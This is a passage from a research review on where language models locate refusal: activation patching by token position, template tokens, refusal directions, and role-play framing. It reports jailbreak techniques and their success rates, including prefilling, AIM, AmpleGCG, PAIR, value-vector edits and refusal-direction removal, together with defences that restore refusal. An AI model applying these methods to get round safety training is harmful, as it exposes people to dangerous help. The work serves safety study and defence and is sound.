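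Several errors could have this effect. The procedure may have replaced only part of each state, or copied states between different layers. The captions of the paper's heatmaps hint at the latter, since they describe attention blocks as "utilized in" layer 0. Prompts of unequal length could also cause errors in other pairs. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, shortens the donor's sequence of states to the recipient's length and copies the states in order. If one prompt has an extra token in the middle, every later state is copied to the wrong position. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* avoids this by matching fixed markers in the two prompts and interpolating between them.

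The token-level experiments probably used the same procedure and so have the same problem. It matters most in the middle layers, where the localised and distributed hypotheses differ. Patching a whole layer there did almost nothing, so the weak effects of patching each quarter alone are uninformative. They would be good evidence for distributed information if the whole-layer patch had closed the full gap. Repeating the experiments on pairs of equal length, after confirming that the whole-layer IE equals the gap, would resolve this.

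### Which words each quarter contains

The position of the changed words partly determines the result in advance. In the firearms and bomb examples, the two prompts differ only in the last two words. If each word is one token and the prompt has no chat template, the first three quarters have identical states in both runs, so their IE must be exactly zero at every layer and the final quarter must account for the whole effect.

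Other pairs differ earlier. "Exploit" is the sixth of 13 words in the request about software vulnerabilities, which puts it in the second quarter. Changed words like this probably explain the small early-layer effects in the second and third quarters, because replacing a changed word's early-layer state is nearly the same as changing the word itself. Ganguli and Moraffah suggest instead that these effects come from the model computing whether the prompt is harmful.

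Many of the prompts open with phrases such as "Write a tutorial on how to", which are the same in both versions, so the architecture guarantees zero effect there. That result has no bearing on adversarial text, although they also suggest that the lack of any effect in the first quarter could explain why adversarial text at the start of a prompt is so effective.

The contents of the final quarter depend on whether the study used a chat template. In the 34-token baking example, the last eight positions would contain "bake", "bread", a full stop and all five template tokens, so an effect there could come from the request, the template or both. Ganguli and Moraffah's examples suggest that they used no template. In their test of a steering defence, the undefended model continued the user's sentence instead of answering it, following the bomb request with "explosive device made by" and a request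 for a game about violence against civilians with ", including children,".

If the patching experiments also lacked a template, the final quarter contained only the last words of the request, so the study gives no evidence on whether template tokens collect a refusal signal. A better design would include the template and measure the effect separately at the changed words, the other request tokens, the template tokens and the final position. It would also vary where the changed word falls, so that a strong effect at the end could not be due only to the harmful word being there.

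### One word or a whole answer

Like other first-word scores, the IE favours the final position, and the late-layer rise in the final quarter may largely reflect this.

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) shows how much the length of the scored answer can matter. Mehrafarin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve arithmetic problems by writing out the steps. They then copied the hidden state at one token of the written steps into the final position of a second run, in which the model had to answer the same problem directly.

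Patching in states from the first quarter of the working led to the right answer most often, 33.6 percent of the time for Llama, compared with 22.0 percent for the last quarter. But the ranking depended on how much the model could write after the patch. When it was limited to fewer than 25 tokens, it solved the most problems with states from the last quarter, though only after a search over at least 50 combinations of position and layer. With two longer limits, it solved 71 and 80 percent of the problems using the best combination in the first quarter, and at most 24 percent using the best in any other quarter.

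These quarters describe where the copied state came from, and the task was arithmetic, so the numbers do not apply to refusal. They do show that a short answer, the shortest being a next-word score, can favour late positions even when earlier ones hold more useful information.

Gupta and colleagues found a related effect in TabPFN. When the model predicted one value, copying the activations at that value's position fully recovered the prediction, but no single position recovered the score averaged over 64 predictions. A language model's whole answer resembles the second case because it consists of many predictions.

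Judging full answers would therefore reduce the bias towards the end. *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding where to intervene on behaviours spread over many tokens of a long answer. A simpler check would be to patch the final quarter without its last position. If the effect disappeared, the final quarter's advantage would come from that position, which produces the next word.

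### States the model never produces

Copying hidden states between positions can create states that no ordinary prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate the problem with states that are pairs of numbers and always lie within a circle. If the circle has radius 1 and is centred on (0, 0), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both valid states. Combining the first number of one with the second number of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. They prove that swaps of this kind eventually produce invalid states for almost any shape, and found such states in real models with three common methods.

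A token-to-group patch puts the same state at several neighbouring positions whose original tokens were different words. A group-to-token patch that averages states puts a blend of several tokens' states at one position. In both cases, later layers receive input unlike anything in training.

Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless if it does not affect later layers. They call it pernicious if it activates pathways that ordinary prompts do not use, because the model's behaviour may then match the experimenter's prediction for the wrong reason. An unnatural state may be acceptable if the experimenter wants to know only whether a patch can change an answer, but it is a greater problem for a claim about where the model normally stores information.

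Damage can push the IE in either direction. In the earlier example, the harmful run gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and the harmless run gives it 0.1. If a patch damages the model so that "Sorry" and "Sure" are equally likely, the IE is 0.8, half the maximum, even though the patch transferred no information about harm. If the patch makes the model give an unrelated word a probability of 1, the IE is −0.4. The small token-to-group effect could therefore reflect damage.

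One control is to replace the original state with a random vector of the same length. Mehrafarin and colleagues did this for the patches that had produced correct answers, and 20.7 percent still produced correct answers. Those patches might have needed only a disturbance, while the rest failed without the real state's content.

A closer control for token-to-group patches would copy one state from the harmful run across its own quarter of that run. This introduces nothing from the harmless prompt, so any change in the output would come from the repetition. The group-to-token control would merge the states in a quarter of the harmful run and write the result back into that run. Subtracting the effects of these controls from the reported effects would give a better estimate of what the harmless states contributed.

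Experimenters can also measure how unusual a patched state is, for example by its Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average state, adjusted for how much states normally vary in each direction. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests detectors of misleading patches on cases where the correct verdict is known. It also describes earlier work that trained a diffusion model on normal hidden states and used it to move edited states closer to these. But a state can look normal by itself and not fit with its neighbours, so checking one position at a time could miss the main problem with token-to-group patches.

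### Base models and refusal

Four of the six models had no instruction training and probably refuse few harmful requests, although they may have learned some refusals from their training text. The final quarter dominated in these models too. If the same pattern appears with and without refusal training, it is more likely to reflect how language models predict the next word in general than an effect of that training.

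The study's results for MLP blocks support the same conclusion. In the late layers, the largest effects of replacing an MLP block's output were about 0.15 in both the base model Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version, and about 0.25 in the base model Qwen2.5-3B. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, however, instruction training raised the largest effect from about 0.01 to about 0.05. These figures are not divided by the baseline gap, so they give only a rough comparison.

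Even the instruction-tuned models may not have been refusing, since Yeo and colleagues found that models refuse much less often without the chat template. A direct test would be to run an instruction-tuned model with its template, record which prompts it refuses, and patch hidden states only on those prompts. Running the same pairs on its base version would show how much of the effect comes from instruction training.

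### Harmful against harmless, or refused against answered

Replacing "bomb" with "book" changes the prompt's topic and the words likely to come next as well as its harmfulness, and the IE includes the effects of all these changes. In the bomb example, the patch changed the most likely token from "calor" to "shelter". Ganguli and Moraffah take this as evidence of a bypassed safeguard, but neither token begins a refusal, and both are ordinary ways to continue after "bomb".

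*Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) examined which neurons in two language models were responsible for toxic text. Toxicity looked less localised after adjusting for the topic of the conversation. This result is about neurons, but a change of topic could also create a false impression of localisation in studies of positions.

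Pairs of harmless prompts would provide a baseline. If replacing "cake" with "book" gives the same pattern across the four quarters as replacing "bomb" with "book", the pattern has nothing to do with harm. To study refusal itself, the two prompts should differ in whether the model refuses but otherwise be as similar as possible. Xu and colleagues did this by rephrasing refused statements as questions, and *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* also patched between refused and answered prompts. For Xu and colleagues' prompts, replacing the state at the final position often did not remove the refusal.

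The score should measure refusal too. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) uses a fixed set $R$ of words that open refusals, such as "Sorry", and a set $C$ of words that open helpful answers, such as "Sure". If $z_w$ is the logit of word $w$, the score is

$$G = \log\sum_{w \in R}e^{z_w} - \log\sum_{w \in C}e^{z_w}.$$

Changing the next word from "calor" to "shelter" affects this score only if it also shifts the balance between refusal and compliance words. The paper checked the measure against full answers from one model, Qwen2.5-Omni. All 300 refusals began with "I'm", and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". It also compared removing the refusal direction with removing random directions. Both checks would be easy to add to an experiment on token positions. The score still covers only the first word, so using it would not remove the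 bias towards the final position.

### The suggestion about joking and fictional cues

Ganguli and Moraffah hypothesise that the final quarter may dominate because a prompt can end with a phrase that marks the request as a joke or sets it in a video game. Their experiments do not test this, because the harmless prompts replace the harmful words instead of adding such a phrase. The final quarter also dominates on prompts that do not end with such a phrase, including the requests about bombs and firearms, so these phrases cannot be the general explanation.

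A patching experiment could test the idea directly by comparing joking and serious remarks placed before and after a request. It would need requests that the model answers when the remark is joking but refuses when it is serious. The joking run would be the donor and the serious run the recipient.

When the remark follows the request, the two runs have identical states over the request, so any effect must come from the remark or the template tokens. A strong effect at the end of the prompt is then weak evidence that refusal is localised there. When the remark comes first, every later state can differ. If patching the end of the prompt has the largest effect only because cues tend to appear there, that effect should now be much weaker in the middle layers, and patching the remark or the request should have more effect. If the template tokens collect the information wherever it appears, patching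 them should still turn the refusal into an answer.

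## Editing chosen positions: template tokens and the refusal direction

Experimenters can test positions without matching two whole prompts token by token. They can change the information later tokens receive from the template, insert template tokens where they would not normally appear, or push hidden states along a refusal direction at chosen positions. Patching maps had already shown strong effects at template tokens, but these tokens also come at the end of the prompt, so the maps could not show whether the effects came from the type of token or its position.

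### Where the final position looks

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed that models rely too heavily on the template tokens before the answer when deciding whether to refuse. They tested six chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama and Mistral families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and paired each harmful instruction with a harmless one of the same length in tokens.

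They started with attention. For an attention head $h$ in layer $\ell$, let $\alpha_R(\ell,h)$ be the share of the final position's attention that goes to region $R$, averaged over prompts, where $R$ is either the request or the template. The shift is

$$\delta_R(\ell,h) = \alpha_R^{\text{harmful}}(\ell,h) - \alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}(\ell,h).$$

A head that gives the template 20 percent of its attention on harmless prompts and 50 percent on harmful ones has a shift of 0.3. In all six models, the largest shifts were mostly towards the template and away from the request. In one layer-17 head of Llama-3-8B, the final position focused on "tea" when the request was about green tea, but on "assistant" in the template when the request was about getting past plagiarism detection.

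The two shifts are not independent evidence, because a head's attention weights add up to 1, so more weight on one region usually means less on another. A high weight also doesn't show that the head draws any information relevant to refusal from that region.

### Two routes to the final position

Leong and colleagues next changed the information that the heads carry. A head's output at the final position $T$ is a weighted sum of value vectors, one for each position it can reach:

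$$o_T = \left(\sum_{i \le T} A_{T,i}\,v_i\right)W_O, \qquad v_i = x_iW_V,$$

where $A_{T,i}$ is the attention weight on position $i$, $x_i$ is the hidden state there, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. In a harmful prompt, they replaced the value vectors of either the request or the template with those from the harmless partner. They left the final position's own value vector alone. This test still needed a donor prompt, but it changed only what the heads read.

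The score measured how far the final position's last-layer state lay towards the harmless prompts, along a direction that separated the two groups with 98.7 percent accuracy. Leong and colleagues ranked the heads by importance and added them to the patch in that order. Patching a few heads over the template changed the score substantially, whereas patching over the request changed it little, and in most models a large gap remained even with hundreds of heads patched.

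In this design, the model has already processed everything before the last token, so replacing the request's value vectors blocks only the direct route from the request to the final position. Any information from the request already stored at the other template tokens remains unchanged. The result is good evidence that, in these models, information about harm reaches the final position mainly through the few template tokens before it. This supports localisation near the end of the prompt, though not at the final position alone.

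The patch combines heads from different depths, so the result does not show the layer at which the template tokens take over from the request. The score also comes from the state that produces the first word of the response, and the paired prompts differ in topic as well as harmfulness.

Arditi and colleagues found signs of the direct route in a different model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. The eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction at the final position normally attend to the request. Appending a suffix, found by automated search, that defeats refusal shifted their attention to the suffix and greatly reduced their contribution. Random suffixes of the same length did not have this effect.

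This result comes from one small model and one suffix, but it fits the distributed hypothesis, which predicts that the heads writing the refusal signal attend to the request. Leong and colleagues did not test a Qwen model, so the two results may differ because the models do. Attention weights are also weaker evidence than the effects of changing the value vectors.

### Editing the template while the model answers

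Leong and colleagues then kept the edit in place while the models wrote full answers. At each answer token, they replaced the template's value vectors in some of the heads, presumably with vectors from a harmless prompt. The models complied with harmful requests about as often as, or more often than, they did under three established attacks. The edit's advantage was clearest in the two Llama-3 models. On the 8B version, it did better than the best of the three attacks, which succeeded 56.6 percent of the time.

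The edit left the request tokens' states unchanged. Complying with a request requires information about its content, so the answer tokens must have obtained that information from somewhere other than the edited values. A model may therefore take the topic of its answer from the request tokens and the decision to refuse from the template. Applying the same edit to the request tokens instead would be a useful control. The comparison with attacks does not provide this control, because an attack changes the prompt itself.

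The signal at the template tokens also tracked whether an attack succeeded. In Llama-3-8B, Leong and colleagues measured how often the state at each template token counted as harmful. At the last few template tokens, this rate started low and rose sharply in the middle layers when an attack failed, reaching about the level of plain harmful requests, but rose only modestly when an attack succeeded. Zhao and colleagues had found that states at the end of the template group by whether the model refuses, so what Leong and colleagues call a harm signal may partly reflect the coming refusal.

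### Loosening the dependence on the template

If refusal depends on a check at the template, a second check during the answer should make it harder to bypass. Leong and colleagues took a harm direction $d$ from a template token and applied it to the state $x_i$ at each answer token:

$$x_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} x_i + \alpha d & \text{if } x_i \cdot d > \lambda,\\ x_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

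The threshold $\lambda$ determines when the model's own text counts as harmful, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method pushes the model towards refusal. The method works because directions from the template also separate harmful from harmless answers. In Llama-3-8B, directions from the middle layers separated them fairly accurately over the first 50 answer tokens.

| Model | Attack | Success without the added check | Success with it |
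|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | AIM, a hand-written role-play prompt | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AmpleGCG, machine-generated suffixes | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | PAIR, repeated rewriting by another model | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

A direction from the template can therefore also cause refusal at ordinary words in the answer. Leong and colleagues call this "detaching" the safety mechanism from the template, but they acknowledge that the model keeps the shortcut it learned in training. The experiment adds a check but leaves the original one as vulnerable as before.

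### Repeating the assistant header in the middle of an answer

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) moved the template tokens. Their stress test uses prefilling, which begins the model's answer with harmful text that the model has to continue. They obtained long passages of this text from a GPT model they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

A 25-token prefill cut refusal from nearly 100 percent to below 10 percent in several models on a standard set of harmful requests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate fell below 25 percent with a 100-token prefill.

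Zhang and colleagues restored refusal in four steps.

1. Pause the answer at regular intervals and make a copy of the conversation.
2. Add the assistant header to the copy. These are the template tokens that normally stand between the user's message and the answer.
3. Let the model write up to 20 more tokens.
4. If they contain a refusal, stop the original answer and return the refusal. Otherwise, discard the copy and carry on.

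With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95 percent of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. In another version, a probe reads the hidden state at the inserted header and stops the answer if it detects harm. This version needs access to hidden states, which Anthropic does not provide for Claude. The table gives refusal rates for Gemma-2-9B after 500 harmful tokens, on four sets of harmful requests.

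| Defence | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Training to refuse in mid-answer | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Header inserted, model writes on | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Header inserted, probe reads its state | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

The probe wrongly flagged 0.4 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts. It also caught harmful answers that the model failed to refuse after the header. The gap between the probe and the model's own refusals was larger in a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, where the probe stayed near 100 percent but the model refused less reliably. The state at a header can thus indicate that a conversation is harmful even when the model continues it.

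### Why the header makes harm readable

Zhang and colleagues compared probes at the inserted header with probes at the last word the model had written. They sampled harmful and harmless answers every 25 tokens, up to 500. The header probes were more than 99.5 percent accurate across model families and outperformed the last-word probes at every layer.

Both positions in this comparison come at the end of the text and can attend to everything before them, so how easily harm can be read from a position also depends on the kind of token there. In the middle of a sentence, the model mainly has to predict the next word, which may have little to do with harm. At the header, the model learned to choose between refusing and answering, so it probably also learned to use attention to collect evidence of harm there.

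As at the end of a prompt, header states can differ only because of the preceding text. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, states from harmful and harmless conversations overlapped immediately after the prompt. As the answers grew longer, the header states separated, while the last-word states overlapped more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that header tokens act as "aggregators" of evidence spread over the preceding text. The word "assistant" often gave the clearest signal, and a plain line break worked much less well.

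The growing signal suggests, but does not prove, that the header adds up many weak cues, because a longer answer is also more likely to contain one unmistakable passage. Blocking the header's attention to different parts of the answer would distinguish these two explanations.

The restored refusals may also occur because the header ends the harmful turn and starts a new one, so the model no longer has to continue an unfinished sentence. This does not explain the probe's success, because harmful and harmless conversations receive the same header. But much of the evidence in this test comes from the model's own answer, so the test shows less about how the header at the end of a prompt combines a request with a role-play or a joke.

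The signal at the header that normally supports refusal can persist after a model stops refusing. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on harmful answers, the header probe still led to refusal in about 90 percent of prefill tests. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that such fine-tuning barely changes how a model represents harm.

### Computing the refusal direction

The most widely used edit changes hidden states along a refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues computed this direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each layer $l$ and each template token $i$ after the instruction, they subtracted the average hidden state for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, $r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$, without scaling the result to length 1.

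A model with 32 layers and five template tokens has 160 of these vectors. Arditi and colleagues tested each one and kept the vector $r$ that best controlled refusal without otherwise changing the model much. Adding it to a state $x$, or removing it, works as follows:

$$x' = x + r \quad \text{(addition)}, \qquad x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r \quad \text{(removal)},$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. If $\hat r$ is (1, 0), removal changes the state (4, 7) to (0, 7). The state keeps everything except its value along the refusal direction.

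In 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing the refusal direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, responding that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from a template token, but they looked for candidates only at template tokens, not at the words of the request, so its origin is not evidence for the localised hypothesis. They also made both edits at every position, adding the direction at one layer and removing it at all layers, so the edits cannot show which positions refusal depends on.

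### Template tokens before the request

In an ordinary chat model, causal masking prevents the template tokens before the request from carrying any information about it. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin et al., 2025) studied models without this restriction. A masked diffusion language model starts with blanks in place of the answer and fills them in over several steps. Its attention runs in both directions, so a token at the start of the prompt can carry information about later tokens.

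Shnaidman and colleagues computed refusal directions at template tokens on both sides of the request in three such models, and removed each direction at every position, layer and step. In two versions of LLaDA, removing directions computed at some tokens before the request weakened safety about as much as removing those computed at tokens after it. The third model, MMaDA, showed no clear pattern by position, though it was less safe to begin with.

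When template tokens at the start of the prompt can attend to the request, some of them also carry a usable refusal signal. Causal masking therefore explains part of why the signal is concentrated at the end of the prompt in ordinary models. Together with the header experiment, this suggests that template tokens are good places to find the signal wherever they appear in the prompt.

The best position still came after the request in all three models, which causal masking cannot explain. The later tokens may be more useful for starting the answer because they are next to it. Like Arditi and colleagues, Shnaidman and colleagues considered only template tokens as sources, so their comparison leaves out the request itself.

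### Editing every position, the prompt or a single token

Other experiments have added a refusal direction at fewer positions. The table compares them with the original edits.

| Study and edit | Positions edited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues, removal | All positions in the prompt and answer | Far fewer refusals of harmful requests |
| Arditi and colleagues, addition | All positions in the prompt and answer | Refusals of harmless requests |
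| *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, addition | Prompt only | Refusals of three harmless requests |
| Finlayson and colleagues, addition | First answer token only | Refusal of a harmless request |

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes attention spreading the refusal signal over many positions in the middle layers, which would explain why researchers edit all positions. Its experiments on Gemma-2-2b-it show that it is unnecessary to edit the answer as well as the prompt. They used three harmless requests, such as how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, each close to something the model might refuse.

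The write-up also reports pushing the prompt's states at layer 5 along more specific features. Pushing along a feature for infectious disease made the model refuse the bacterium request and warn of a "potentially dangerous pathogen". With the general refusal direction, the model also refused, but its warnings were broader and concerned safety and ethics. The early edit seems to have changed how the model understood the request, which then led to refusal. But the edit covered every prompt token, and the method for finding features summed their estimated effects over all tokens, so the results do not show whether "bacteria" mattered more than the words around it.

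Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, edited only one position, the first token of the answer. They had been studying why models keep writing coherent text after an experimenter disturbs their hidden states. They passed many artificial states through several layers and looked for regions, which they call basins, where nearby states became more alike. Later layers tend to pull a slightly disturbed state back into its basin, which reduces the effect of the disturbance.

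Llama 3 8B Instruct's states fall into two basins along the refusal direction, one for helpful answers and one for refusals. Finlayson and colleagues asked the model why the sky is blue and pushed the state at the first answer token into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the states at later answer tokens mostly fell into the refusal basin without any further push.

They report that this affects behaviour in the same way as the usual weaker push at every position, but they illustrate it with a single harmless question and give no refusal rate. The prompt's states did not change, so a refusal can begin after the prompt even when those states still represent a harmless question. Once it begins, later tokens can attend to the changed state and to the refusal's opening words. Conversely, prefilling an answer with a few harmful words can prevent a refusal.

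A strong push can trigger a refusal at a position that does not normally determine whether the model refuses. The basins also make negative results harder to interpret. If a weak push at one position has no effect, later layers may have corrected it, and a stronger push there might work.

None of these edits is limited to a single prompt position. To compare request tokens with template tokens, an experimenter could add the direction at one prompt token and one layer, then repeat this for other tokens and layers. Removing the direction from one position at a time would test which positions are necessary for refusal.

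### Models without attention

If refusal depended on looking back at particular words, models that cannot do this might refuse in a different way. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested this with several kinds of model. One is Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model. Instead of attention, each layer keeps a running summary of the text so far:

$$s_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)\,s_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t.$$

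Here $s_t$ is the summary after position $t$ and $x_t$ is the new input. The fixed matrix $A$ affects how quickly old information fades, while $\Delta_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the input and control how much of it enters the summary. A later position can access the word "bomb" only through what the summary still holds.

Bosco and Srinivasan ran the same prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and each of the other models, then found a rotation that lined up their hidden states. They used the rotation to map Llama's refusal direction into the other model, then removed that direction there. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer.

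| Model and part edited | No edit | Llama's direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6, another recurrent model | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space part | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention part | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, removing the model's own refusal direction had almost the same effect as removing Llama's, at 41.5 percent. The RWKV-6 result is weaker because removing a random direction also produced many unsafe answers. In Zamba2, which combines attention with state-space layers, removing the direction had a clear effect only in the state-space part. The rotation matters because two models can represent the same information along different directions. This may be why Shnaidman and colleagues could not reliably transfer a direction from LLaDA to Llama 3 without a rotation.

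A refusal direction can therefore work in a model that has to compress the prompt as it processes it. Finding one in a transformer is not evidence that late layers draw on many separate positions. It also doesn't show that the transformer compresses the prompt into one position, because attention, which Falcon-Mamba lacks, allows it to read earlier positions directly.

Bosco and Srinivasan also conclude that it matters where an experimenter estimates the direction, not where they apply it. "Where" here means a component inside a layer, not a token in the prompt. At each position, a layer computes an output and adds it to the hidden state. Bosco and Srinivasan compared directions estimated from this output with directions estimated from the hidden state after the addition. They tested the directions by using them to defend Falcon-Mamba against a jailbreak that normally succeeded 98 percent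 of the time.

Pushing either the fresh output or the hidden state along the fresh-output direction resulted in a jailbreak success rate of 6 percent. A push of the same size along the hidden-state direction left the rate at 100 percent because the model's text broke down. Smaller pushes along the hidden-state direction sometimes helped, so the result does not contradict the many successful experiments that use hidden states.

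In transformers, estimating the direction from an MLP block's own output worked at least as well in this test as estimating it from attention output. The MLP processes each position separately, so an experimenter does not need to estimate the direction at attention, where information moves between positions. The edits covered the whole answer, and the experiments did not compare individual prompt tokens.

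### Spread over layers is not spread over positions

Removing a direction from every token position at one layer tests whether refusal depends on that layer, but it doesn't show which positions matter. To test whether refusal depends on a particular position, researchers can remove the direction at that position in every layer.

*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* computed a separate refusal direction for each layer at the final position, then removed it at every position in that layer. The table shows how this changed the first-word refusal score of Qwen2.5-Omni, which has 28 layers. The score averaged 6.85 on harmful requests before any edit.

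| Layers edited | Change in refusal score |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.10 |
| 14 | −2.51 |
| 16 | −7.10 |
| 17 | −9.19 |
| 20 | −5.43 |
| 8 to 15 together | −6.01 |

Harmful and harmless requests were almost perfectly distinguishable at layer 8, yet removing the direction there had almost no effect. Later layers may have restored what the edit removed. Editing layers 8 to 15 together had a large effect, but so did editing layer 15 alone, so the test cannot show how much the earlier layers contribute together. Part of the effect also depended on the choice of harmless prompts. With more natural ones, the change at layer 16 shrank to −1.79, but was still far larger than the change at layer 8.

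Suppose an experimenter removed each layer's own direction in all layers except the one with the strongest effect, and refusal still disappeared. That would show that the strongest layer cannot sustain refusal by itself, so refusal could be described as distributed across layers. The result would not show how refusal is distributed across token positions, because each layer could hold the whole signal at the final position or spread it over a hundred positions.

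How a model recovers the refusal direction also depends on whether an edit removes it from an entire layer or from one position. In the first case, later layers have to rebuild it from other information in the hidden states. In the second, attention can copy it back from another position that still has it. A model could recover well in one case and poorly in the other.

Another experiment in the paper measured how strongly each prompt's final position expressed the direction before removing it at layer 16, then added that amount back at every position. This recovered 95 percent of the lost score. Adding it back only at the final position would have shown how much of the score depends on that position.

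## How role-play framing changes states at the request and before the answer

Most of a role-play jailbreak prompt can be framing, while the harmful request stays word for word the same. Experimenters can therefore measure the framing's effect on hidden states separately at the request tokens and at the template tokens. Chowdhury and colleagues did this in four models, then edited the states at the template tokens to see whether refusal returned.

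### Matched requests with and without framing

Chowdhury and colleagues used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, another public collection. For each one, they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output but no harmful aim. They presented each request alone and inside four framings: an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence briefing, a simulated attack by a security team and a historical case study. Each framing has a persona and assignment before the request, a scenario that introduces and surrounds it, and closing instructions on the task, the rules and the form of the answer.

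The harmful and harmless requests have identical framing, so the framing's words alone can't explain a difference between their hidden states. Bosco and Srinivasan trained their harm detector on harmful and harmless prompts in jailbreak templates for the same reason. Doda's probes often missed framed requests at the final position, but Doda's work did not include such a comparison.

Framing can only reverse a refusal that would otherwise happen, so Chowdhury and colleagues kept only the pairs whose harmful request the model refused on its own. They then split these pairs by whether the framing reversed the refusal. A reversed refusal isn't always a harmful answer, since the model may write something safe or irrelevant instead.

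### Harmfulness retention and refusal transfer

At each layer, the study averages the hidden states over the request tokens, then over all the pairs in a group, and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. Let $r$ be this difference without framing and $\delta$ the difference with framing. The projection score is the share of the original difference that remains in its original direction:

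$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}.$$

The score for the request tokens is called harmfulness retention. The same calculation at the template tokens gives refusal transfer.

Suppose hidden states have two dimensions and $r$ is (4, 0) at both the request and the template tokens. If the framed difference is (3, 1) at the request, harmfulness retention is 12/16, or 0.75. If it is (1, 2) at the template tokens, refusal transfer is 4/16, or 0.25. A score of 1 would mean the framing left the difference along $r$ unchanged, and a score of 0 would mean the framing removed it.

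The table gives refusal rates for harmful requests, averaged over the four framings, and the scores in the last quarter of the layers. Qwen3-14B, run without its reasoning mode, refused no framed requests, so it has no score for retained refusals.

| Model and benchmark | Refused alone | Refused with framing | Harmfulness retention, refusal reversed | Refusal transfer, refusal reversed | Refusal transfer, refusal retained |
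|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 87.9% | 5.9% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench | 52.7% | 4.2% | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvBench | 96.5% | 5.7% | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B, AdvBench | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.76 | 0.07 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 54.2% | 10.4% | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HarmBench | 41.0% | 5.9% | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 49.5% | 4.8% | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
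| Qwen3-14B, HarmBench | 69.8% | 0.0% | 0.88 | 0.09 | – |

Under role-play framing, most of the difference between the model's states for harmful and harmless requests remains at the request tokens but not at the template tokens. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. Harmfulness retention was about the same whether or not the model still refused, but refusal transfer was higher when it did.

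A low score can mean that the difference has shrunk, changed direction, or both. In the example, (1, 2) is 56 percent as long as (4, 0) and has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with it. Multiplying these numbers gives the score of 0.25. At Llama's template tokens on AdvBench, the framed difference was 29 percent as long as the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.47. At the request tokens, it was 99 percent as long, with a similarity of 0.81.

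Some of these averages come from very small groups. Llama still refused only 4 AdvBench requests in the academic framing, compared with 64 in the historical one. When Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the comparison using one shared reference from separate requests and leaving out small groups, refusal transfer was still 0.22 to 0.45 higher for retained refusals in the three models that had any.

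Another weakness is that a phrase-matching program labelled refusals for every model but Qwen3, and it probably missed many of Gemma's. When a language model classified a new set of Gemma's answers to about half the AdvBench requests, without framing, it labelled 98.8 percent as refusals, compared with 52.7 percent in the table. The framed prompts for Llama and Qwen also lacked the short system text that the unframed ones had. This probably doesn't explain the pattern, because Gemma showed it too and had no system text in either case.

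### What the two scores can and cannot separate

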